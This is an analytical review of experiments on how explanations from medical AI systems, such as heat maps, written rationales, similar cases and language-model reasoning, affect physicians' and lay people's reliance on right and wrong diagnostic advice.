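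All of the advice in this experiment was correct, so its result does not conflict with the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. Physicians could agree with the suggested diagnosis, agree with a slight modification or offer an alternative, and either form of agreement counted as accurate. A physician who agreed every time without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured adherence to correct advice and could not measure over-reliance. The arrows may have helped physicians see the disease, or may only have made them more willing to agree.

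The arrows also marked the abnormality itself, whereas the areas marked on a heat map may have nothing to do with disease. A senior radiologist had placed the arrows, and six more radiologists had checked the material. A physician could look where an arrow pointed and see the evidence for the diagnosis. Arrows could still mislead if the diagnosis were wrong, as the AI's false marks did in the brain-scan experiment.

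*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, tested the effect of wrong advice in similar cases, but did not test explanations. Each of 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency physicians received six correct suggestions and two incorrect ones. Both groups were nearly 40 points less accurate when the advice was wrong, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Some might have missed those diagnoses even without advice, but the study had no group working without it for comparison.

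Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that readers often overlook. A correct arrow would be most useful there. When the advice is wrong, an arrow elsewhere in the image could draw the physician's eye further from the disease. Gaube and colleagues suspected that participants in the second experiment would also have followed wrong advice, but left testing how explanations would affect them to future research.

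### Whether physicians look at explanations

An explanation such as a heat map can expose an error only if the physician looks at it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six fictional patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed doses said to come from an AI system, and the physicians could revise their own doses.

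Four of the recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. In one unsafe scenario, the system advised a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. Four explanations appeared with every recommendation:

- a written statement of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
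- the five pieces of patient data that contributed most;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

The physicians' eyes fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter, from 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but the increase was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians from unsafe advice, but also warned that 19 people were too few to detect a difference of this size. It therefore remains unclear whether physicians turn to explanations for help when advice looks dangerous.

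A more basic problem with using this result to judge explanations is that the explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues did this to keep the experiment simple, and list it as a limitation. A physician who studied the explanations of an unsafe dose might notice that they fitted it poorly, but they contained no information about how a faulty system had arrived at that dose.

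On average, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations as a whole at 3.2 out of 4, but how useful they found each type did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. They also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have studied the AI displays less intently, though blinking is an indirect measure of concentration.

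A companion paper, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), reports the treatment decisions of all 38 physicians in the simulation, including those whose eyes the equipment could not track. The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have rejected the advice. Even if those cases are counted as stopped, about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

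These physicians did much better than the radiologists who followed planted errors in mammograms. However, the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and the physicians had no time limit. They had chosen doses before seeing the advice, and the researchers had told them that no one had yet tested the system prospectively. Any of these conditions could have made them more critical. The explanations might have helped too, but there is no way to tell because every physician saw them.

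Festor and colleagues found no significant increase in how often physicians looked at the monitor or chart after unsafe advice compared with safe advice. They took this as a lack of any outward effort to "debug" the recommendation. That may be too harsh, since the physicians had examined the same information a few minutes earlier and had already written a prescription. They may have remembered enough to recognize a grossly excessive dose without looking again.

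In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the advised dose. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted doses they had planned to stop. Colleagues, as well as on-screen explanations, can therefore persuade a physician on a ward, but two people are too few to estimate how often colleagues do so.

A physician who looks at an explanation may still follow bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite two experiments on the effect of explanations. In one, by Shafti and colleagues, advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. In an earlier experiment, by Jacobs and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following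 deliberately poor recommendations when choosing antidepressants.

### Slower when they disagree

Time is another measure of engagement. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals to decide whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19. The participants used CORONET, a working tool that estimates how severe the infection will become. For the first five patients, they saw only CORONET's recommendation and a score from 0 to 3. For the last five, they also saw two charts. One showed where the patient fell among earlier patients with known outcomes, and the other used bars to show how far each test result or symptom pushed the score towards admission or discharge.

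| Median time per decision | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Disagreed with the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

With explanations, participants took more than twice as long to disagree as to agree, a highly significant difference. Wysocki and colleagues interpret the longer time as reflection that could reduce automation bias. But that interpretation depends on whether explanations slowed disagreement, and the increase from 61 seconds without an explanation to 84 seconds with one was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). When participants agreed, the time fell from 48 seconds without an explanation to 38 seconds with one, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.04). There is therefore better evidence that people accepted advice faster when it came with an explanation.

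Even that effect may have a simpler cause. Every participant saw the patients in the same order, with the explained cases last, and may have grown quicker with practice or lost interest. Nine finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes, although the researchers expected it to take about half an hour. Disagreements could also take longer because they arise in harder cases, regardless of what the screen shows.

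Two patient cases tested over-reliance directly. CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly recommended discharging both patients, who needed admission because of complications of their cancer treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) followed the wrong advice for the patient shown without an explanation, and 11 (48%) followed it for the patient shown with one. The explanation may not have caused this difference, because the patients had different complications and the difference is only four people.

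The two cases also illustrate an error that most explanations cannot show. The bar chart could list only the information that CORONET had used, so it omitted factors the tool left out, such as the effects of chemotherapy a few days earlier. A participant could read every bar correctly and still miss the error. To notice it, the participant needed to know what the tool was for and think independently about the patient. Of the 23 participants, 13 said the explanation did not change their understanding of when and why the tool was wrong, and four said they understood this less well than before.

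None of these later experiments repeats Jabbour and colleagues' comparison, with random assignment to explanations and a model whose bias the explanation reveals. The result that comes closest to qualifying theirs is from genetics. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Some also saw which areas of the face had influenced the prediction. When the prediction was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 with this explanation and by 0.056 without it. When the prediction was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with the explanation and by 0.296 without it.

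The explanation appears to have made participants more doubtful of wrong predictions and surer of right ones, as one would hope, but the standard errors were large and the differences may be due to chance. The participants' answers were less encouraging, because wrong predictions, with or without the explanation, either had no significant effect or misled people into changing a correct diagnosis. Jabbour's group has since studied a different remedy, software that withholds doubtful predictions instead of explaining them.

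## Four kinds of explanation in skin diagnosis

Physicians have to interpret the coloured areas of a heat map themselves, which may be one reason heat maps did so little to expose biased predictions in the hospital trial. A written rationale is easier to understand, but it may make a wrong prediction more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared heat maps, written rationales, similar cases and a plain prediction in skin diagnosis. They recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

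*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The published version's main accuracy figures, as reported in DHInsights' trade-press article *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the preprint. The experiments took place in 2024, so the written rationales came from a language model that newer ones have since replaced.

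### Four displays and two orders

Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin, with advice from an AI system trained to recognise skin diseases. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays:

- the predicted diagnosis and the system's confidence in it;
- a heat map computed with Grad-CAM;
- three similar images of patients with the predicted diagnosis;
- a written rationale in short bullet points.

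GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the rationale. It received each photograph with the other system's diagnosis and an instruction to give reasons for that diagnosis, so it had to justify wrong diagnoses too. The rationale therefore did not explain how the other system had reached its prediction. The instruction also asked GPT-4V to be brief and to include only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the tone more confident. The similar images had a comparable limitation, because they showed only the predicted disease.

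In the human-first half of the design, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In the AI-first half, they answered after seeing the advice and then reconsidered with it hidden, so that everyone made two decisions per image. Xu and colleagues could measure unaided accuracy, and how advice changed it, only in the human-first half.

### Why the rationale was a mixed blessing for lay people

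The lay people decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The system was right about ten images and wrong about two for every participant. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
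| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that helped more when the advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written rationale therefore seems to have made lay people more willing to agree with the advice without making them better at judging it. Compared with the plain prediction, it widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (*p* = 0.032). Neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant on its own, so the evidence for greater reliance overall is stronger than the evidence for either effect separately.

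The rationale did better overall because the system was right five times out of six. On these figures, advice with a written rationale would make lay people less accurate if the system were right less than about 61% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, told Zewe in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped, but added, "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

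The overall gain also makes the system look more medically useful than it is. Lay people became 11.1 points more accurate on ordinary moles but only 0.5 points more accurate on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be chance. The advice mostly stopped them from mistaking harmless moles for cancer. This prevents worry and unnecessary appointments, but a missed melanoma can be fatal.

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the system was right, poorly rated written rationales raised lay people's accuracy about 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps and about 9 points more than poorly rated sets of similar images. Lay people apparently found even a weak written argument persuasive.

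The flaw could be hard for lay people to find. In one example, the system mistook a dysplastic nevus, an irregular but noncancerous mole, for melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included that "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a dysplastic nevus can be asymmetrical too, and a reader needed to know this to reject the argument. The lay people had learned the standard warning signs in a short tutorial just before the test, and GPT-4V was instructed to use the same list, so a flawed rationale could look like a correct application of what they had been taught.

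### How physicians used right advice

The physicians' task was much harder. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, in order of preference, with no patient history or physical examination. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a temporary rash), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells in the skin). On average, the system was correct on about 9.5 of the 12 photographs.

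Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. Diagnosing skin conditions from photographs alone is difficult even for specialists. MIT News reported that in an earlier study of more than 1,000 doctors, dermatologists correctly diagnosed about 38% of images and general practitioners did worse.

Advice raised the accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, to about 33%. The share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere on their list rose by 43.5 points, to about 60%. A physician who copied every prediction would have scored about 79% on either measure. These totals imply that when the prediction was right, physicians put it first at most about two-fifths of the time. They often seem to have added it lower on the list and kept their own answer at the top.

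That caution was costly when the system was right. The gains for each display, adjusted for differences in the physicians' backgrounds, were as follows.

| Display | Gain in first diagnosis, in points | Gain in top three, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction and confidence | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar cases | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written rationale | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when shown only a prediction. Their first diagnoses improved most with that display, but physicians shown heat maps improved more on the top-three measure. The 8.1-point difference in the first column between the plain prediction and the written rationale was not statistically significant.

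Much of that difference comes from where the groups started. After adjustment, the physicians assigned to the written rationale were 7 points more accurate than the prediction-only group before anyone saw advice, and about 1 point less accurate afterwards. Random assignment can easily produce a starting gap of that size when 153 people are spread across eight combinations of display and order, an average of 19 in each. The rationale may have made physicians use correct advice less, but the two groups' final accuracy was almost the same.

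The physicians' gains also depended on unusually good advice. In the researchers' tests, the system identified an average of 47.8% of cases across the four main diseases, but for the experiment they chose images on which it would be right about 79% of the time. The lay experiment was more realistic in this respect, because its system had scored 85% in testing and was right 83% of the time in the experiment.

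A less accurate system might have worse effects on some patients than on others. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a system with 84% accuracy reduced the difference in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, but one with 47% accuracy increased it. In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, the difference fell from 4.6 points to 2.9 with advice, but this change could be due to chance. The result came from the selected images, so it gives little assurance about how the system usually performs.

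### Confidence that matched accuracy

The written rationale did have one apparent advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they used it. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the rationale, a significant difference. The advantage held when the system was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the match. Among lay people, the rationale also weakened it when the advice was wrong.

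The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy may not support DHInsights' interpretation that they had a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious. Its *p*-value of 0.010 is what one would expect from about 26 data points, far fewer than the number of diagnoses, so the correlation probably compares physicians with one another. If so, it means that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate. An individual physician might still not know which of the 12 diagnoses were wrong, and would need to know that to decide when to ask for a second opinion.

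The rationale also raised physicians' average confidence by 3.5 points, the largest increase of any display, although their accuracy improved least with it. The added confidence was probably reasonable in itself, since these physicians had also become more accurate. But because their confidence rose, the better correlation is weak evidence that the rationale made them more careful.

### How much could wrong advice take away?

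Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the system's errors. When the advice was wrong, the accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses changed by no more than 2.1 points with any display, and none of the changes was significant. The quality of the explanation made no clear difference. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that clinicians form their own diagnosis and use their knowledge to test the AI's, whereas lay people may base their opinion on the explanation.

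However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If their unaided accuracy on these images was the usual 11.5%, adopting the wrong prediction every time would have lowered it by only 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen about six times as much.

When the advice was wrong, lay people who saw a written rationale lost 21.1 points of accuracy from about 70, or 30% of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points, which an experiment with two or three wrong predictions per physician could easily miss. For example, physicians were an estimated 2.8 points more accurate on these cases with the written rationale than with the plain prediction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

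Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways a physician could defer to the system here. A physician might first diagnose psoriasis in a patient with lymphoma, then switch to eczema because the system suggested it. Both answers are wrong, so the score doesn't change even though the physician followed wrong advice. Xu and colleagues report accuracy in these cases rather than how often physicians adopted the wrong prediction, but they give some examples of physicians following it.

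This problem is much smaller in the lay experiment. Lay people had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched from the correct answer to the system's wrong one lost a mark. Physicians could also list doubtful advice second or third while keeping their first choice, which lay people couldn't do. As Xu and colleagues recognise, the two experiments therefore can't show by themselves that medical training explains the difference.

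The written rationale made lay people rely more on the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but there was no sign that it did this to physicians. Physicians who saw only the prediction improved about 35 points more when the advice was right than when it was wrong. With the rationale, the difference was about 22 points. The reduction was not significant, and most of it came from smaller gains when the advice was right, so it may reflect general scepticism more than an ability to spot errors. Even so, one would expect the difference to grow if a fluent explanation persuaded physicians as easily as it persuaded lay people.

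### A measure that counts low scorers as deferential

The researchers best addressed the difference in tasks by giving 320 medical students the same test as the physicians. They counted participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the system was right. After adjustment for factors such as age, experience and knowledge of skin disease, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (*p* = 0.037). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

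This definition cannot distinguish a person who followed the system from one who would have missed the cases anyway. If someone's unaided accuracy is *q* and they see *k* wrong predictions, the chance that they miss all of them without any influence from the advice is

(1 − *q*)ᵏ.

For a physician with 11.5% accuracy who sees two wrong predictions, this chance is 0.885 × 0.885, or about 78%. With three wrong predictions, it is still 69%. Most physicians who never looked at the advice would therefore count as deferential. With two wrong predictions, the chances at other accuracy levels are:

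| Unaided accuracy | Chance of counting as deferential while ignoring the advice |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 90% |
| 11.5% (average physician) | 78% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 69.7% (average lay person) | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the images the system got wrong were no harder for people than the others. If they were harder, the percentages would be even higher.

The measure works better for lay people. Deferential lay people were 65.8% accurate unaided, and the others 72.5%. Since the average was 69.7%, about 42% of lay people must have been deferential, far more than the 9% expected by chance. Difficult images could explain some of the excess, but much of it is more likely due to real deference, because wrong advice also lowered lay people's accuracy.

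A small difference in skill between students and physicians could produce the whole result. If students were right 7.8% of the time without advice, compared with 11.5% for physicians, about 85% of students would miss two cases by chance, 6.7 points more than physicians. Adjusting for experience and self-reported knowledge may remove part of the difference in skill, but neither measures accuracy on these photographs.

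The comparison with students still deserves some weight. It used the same images and free-text answers, and Xu and colleagues found that students relied on the system more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The chance of missing two cases cannot explain the students' greater reliance on right advice. This suggests that physicians were harder to influence, but not that they were better at recognising which advice to reject.

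Columbia DBMI goes further and describes resilience as having "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience." The preprint's figures show a less consistent pattern. Participants with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were deferential significantly less often than those with one to three years, by 16 points, but those with five to ten years, or more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. The physicians averaged only six years of experience, and the results tables include an age category for physicians under 18, which suggests that someone entered their details incorrectly.

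The same arithmetic complicates another of the study's conclusions. Deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, and Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may well be true, particularly of lay people. But among physicians, the measure would produce this pattern even if no one deferred, because someone with 5% accuracy is much more likely to miss both cases than someone with 30%. Deferential physicians also did worse on three short reasoning puzzles, which could mean that they thought less critically about the advice or that less careful physicians made worse diagnoses to begin with.

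### When the advice came first

Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential physicians in the written-rationale group by 19 percentage points. If the two groups compared had about 19 physicians each, that is a difference of roughly four people. The difference fell to 12.1 points and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.150) after adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds and the time they took. Order made almost no difference for physicians shown the plain prediction. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but the difference was not significant for any display after adjustment.

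Final accuracy was almost the same in either order. After the second round, human-first physicians were 2 points less accurate than AI-first physicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points worse to 5 points better. Lay people's final accuracy differed by only half a point. These results do not rule out an effect of order on how people handle the system's errors, because the system was wrong in only about a fifth of the physicians' cases. If seeing the advice first lowered accuracy in those cases by 10 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 2 points.

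The direction of the results fits the anchoring account of automation bias. But the results are too weak to be "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, as Xu and colleagues call them, or to show that those who saw the advice first became "noticeably more likely to defer," as Columbia DBMI says. The measure of deference is especially unsuitable, because most physicians would count as deferential whether they saw the advice before or after making a diagnosis.

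Testing whether physicians resist wrong advice requires physicians who can usually make the diagnosis without help. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* would be better candidates. There, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy in diagnosing melanoma with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20. The two averages combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they do not show whether explanations made the system's errors more persuasive. But because these dermatologists were right about four times out of five, an experiment could detect a drop in their accuracy if explanations did cause harm.

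## Radiologists given a language model's reasoning

The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from an experiment with radiologists who could often make the diagnosis unaided. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each. Those who read a language model's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed the most cases correctly. The paper concludes that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but its results for cases where the model's advice was wrong give that conclusion little support.

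### Four groups and 20 cases

The cases came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from the quiz's answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, three of which received advice from GPT-4. The experiment took place in late 2025, when that model was already old.

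| Group | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no support, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No support | 24 | | |
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% first on list, 80% anywhere | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The reasoning group also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). All three groups that received advice found it about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown these differences.

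Spitzer and colleagues describe the short answer as a diagnosis without explanation, but it averaged 63 words. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and masses in her liver. The short answer listed these findings and suggested metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The reasoning text gave much the same diagnosis in a series of labelled steps. The experiment therefore compared a brief explanation with a longer one, which averaged 189 words. A diagnosis alone might have done better or worse than either.

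The groups were small, and nobody measured the radiologists' skill beforehand. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a few unusually good radiologists in the reasoning group could explain part of its lead.

### Where the extra correct answers came from

If a language model's reasoning reveals its errors, radiologists who read that reasoning should follow wrong diagnoses less often. The researchers graded the model's diagnoses and explanations, and measured how often radiologists followed the diagnosis for each combination of grades.

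| Model's output | Short answer | List | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it as often when it gave its reasoning as when it gave a short answer. The reasoning figure is based on four cases and the short-answer figure apparently on three, so the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. But the results show no sign of the improvement that the researchers' conclusion requires.

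The reasoning group's overall advantage seems to come from cases where the model was right. The published percentages and group sizes imply that this group followed the model's correct diagnosis in 340 of its 460 answers (73.9%), compared with 320 of 480 (66.7%) in the short-answer group. That 7.2-point gap accounts for the whole advantage, so correct answers in cases where the model was wrong must have added about the same amount to both groups' scores. The reasoning group had four such cases and the short-answer group had five, so the reasoning group may have done slightly better per case, but the two sets of cases were not identical.

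Part of the gain also came from the model's more accurate answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) often improves its answers, and here it got one more of the 20 cases right. If radiologists followed the model as often as the short-answer group did, that extra correct diagnosis would account for up to 4.4 of the 7.2 points.

Radiologists who rejected the model's wrong diagnosis often chose another wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below 80%. Its radiologists could therefore have been right in at most about 30% of the cases where the model was wrong, although they rejected the model's diagnosis in 70% of those cases. This means they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another in at least about 40% of the cases where the model was wrong.

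The cases with a right diagnosis and a wrong explanation also fit poorly with the researchers' account. The percentages imply that half of the 16 right diagnoses in the reasoning group came with a flawed explanation, compared with two of 15 in the short-answer group. Longer texts have more room for mistakes. These flaws might have made the radiologists hesitate if they had scrutinised the reasoning, but they followed 94.0% of the diagnoses. They were right to do so, and may have decided by looking at the scan. Still, this suggests that the quality of the reasoning had little influence on them, and Spitzer and colleagues note that its effect on adherence was limited.

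Reasoning looked far better than the list, at 30.4% against 80.0%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses create an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop thinking of others. That is plausible, but the 80.0% may be inflated. The researchers say they counted only agreement with the first diagnosis on the list. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 13 cases, but the published 87.7% and 75.0% cannot come from any split of those cases among 30 radiologists. The 16 cases with the right diagnosis anywhere on the list do produce those figures. If the researchers also counted agreement with any of the five, a radiologist had five ways to match the list but only one to match the other advice.

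The short answers led to no more misplaced confidence in the AI's suggestions than the reasoning did, and the lists gave a reason for every diagnosis and were longer than the reasoning texts. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, nevertheless announced that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence" in the suggestions.

### The researchers' adjustments

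To address the possible objection that the model was more accurate when it reasoned, Spitzer and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for whether its diagnosis and explanation were right. The reasoning group still did better than the short-answer group (*p* = 0.016). The coefficient of 0.504 means the reasoning group's odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high. For a radiologist who would otherwise get 70% right, that is an increase to about 79%.

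This is a fair reply to the claim that the model's accuracy explains everything, but it does not show that radiologists caught more errors, because the coefficient averages over right and wrong advice. Controlling for the explanation also complicates the result, because flawed explanations were much more common in the reasoning group. The regression treats them as a handicap that the group's radiologists overcame, but flawed explanations are part of what comes with showing reasoning.

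When another regression controlled for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the reasoning group's estimated advantage fell to 4.6 points over no support, which was still significant, and to 2.5 points over the short answer. This adjustment may be too severe, since a longer text could help by making people spend more time on a case. After controls for the radiologists' experience and skills, the reasoning group remained clearly ahead of the group without support, but its lead over the short-answer group was no longer significant at the 5% level.

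The researchers also compared the groups on only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either all right or all wrong across every kind of advice. Accuracy was 77.6% without support, 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning, and reasoning had no significant advantage. These percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, which is too small to refute the main result. Because accuracy was so high, the model was probably right in nearly all of them, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about errors. Spitzer and colleagues add that it leaves out the cases where the kind of advice mattered most.

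### The cost of checking

A theory from outside medicine may explain why reasoning text did so little to protect physicians from wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the likely benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the advice take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

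One study used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, because mazes are easy to make harder. Online participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which took much longer to solve alone.

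Participants over-relied more when the same route was written out as directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted. In an exploratory analysis, over-reliance with the written directions was no different from that with the suggestion alone. When the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

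An invented example shows how the trade-off works. A radiologist needs five minutes to diagnose a case alone and is then always right. The system is right 80% of the time. The radiologist treats a wrong diagnosis as equivalent to 20 minutes of lost work, so accepting everything costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes per case. If an explanation takes *v* minutes to check and always reveals an error, the radiologist checks every case and solves one in five afresh, at a cost of

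*v* + 0.2 × 5 = *v* + 1 minutes.

| Strategy | Working time, in minutes | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept without checking | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Solve every case afresh | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Check a one-minute explanation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Check a four-minute explanation | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Glance at a heat map that reveals one error in ten | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Checking is worthwhile here only if it takes less than three minutes. If the system becomes right 95% of the time, accepting everything loses an average of one minute per case, while a one-minute check loses 1.25 minutes in total, so even that check is no longer worthwhile. A better system can therefore make physicians less careful without any change in their character. Counting an error as 20 minutes is far too low from the patient's point of view, but the physician who spends the time checking does not suffer most of the harm.

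The heat map in the last row takes only 12 seconds to look at, but the physician still has to interpret it, so it reveals few errors. Fok and Weld's central argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, regardless of what it reveals about how the model works. Even a poor system is useful if its answers are easy to verify. They imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers, a person who gets 80% right and an AI that gets 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

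Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five where it did, people with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 had that outcome, and in those three, showing the AI's confidence scores without explanations produced it too. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

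A radiologist can quickly check some parts of a reasoning text, such as whether a liver mass it mentions is on the scan. But the diagnosis may be wrong even if the finding is real, just as it may be when a heat map marks the right area. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". They also discuss the opposite case, in which the explanation is faulty but the answer is right. The person may then reject the correct answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

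Fok and Weld's account of choosing between options fits the list of diagnoses less well. They predict that a drawing of one exit route won't help a person find the shortest of three, since the others might be shorter, but that drawings of all three will. Diagnosis is also a choice between options, so a list with reasons for and against each disease should work better than reasoning about a single one. In the radiology experiment it did worse. This may be because three drawn routes are easy to compare, while comparing five short medical arguments takes nearly as much effort as working through the case, so a hurried reader takes the first diagnosis listed.

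*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough test of when written reasons are easy to check. The researchers gave university students either visual puzzles, where they had to find the missing panel of a pattern, or verbal logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of ten questions in both. Each group had 20 students.

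| Task and support | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visual, answer with written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Verbal, answer with written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
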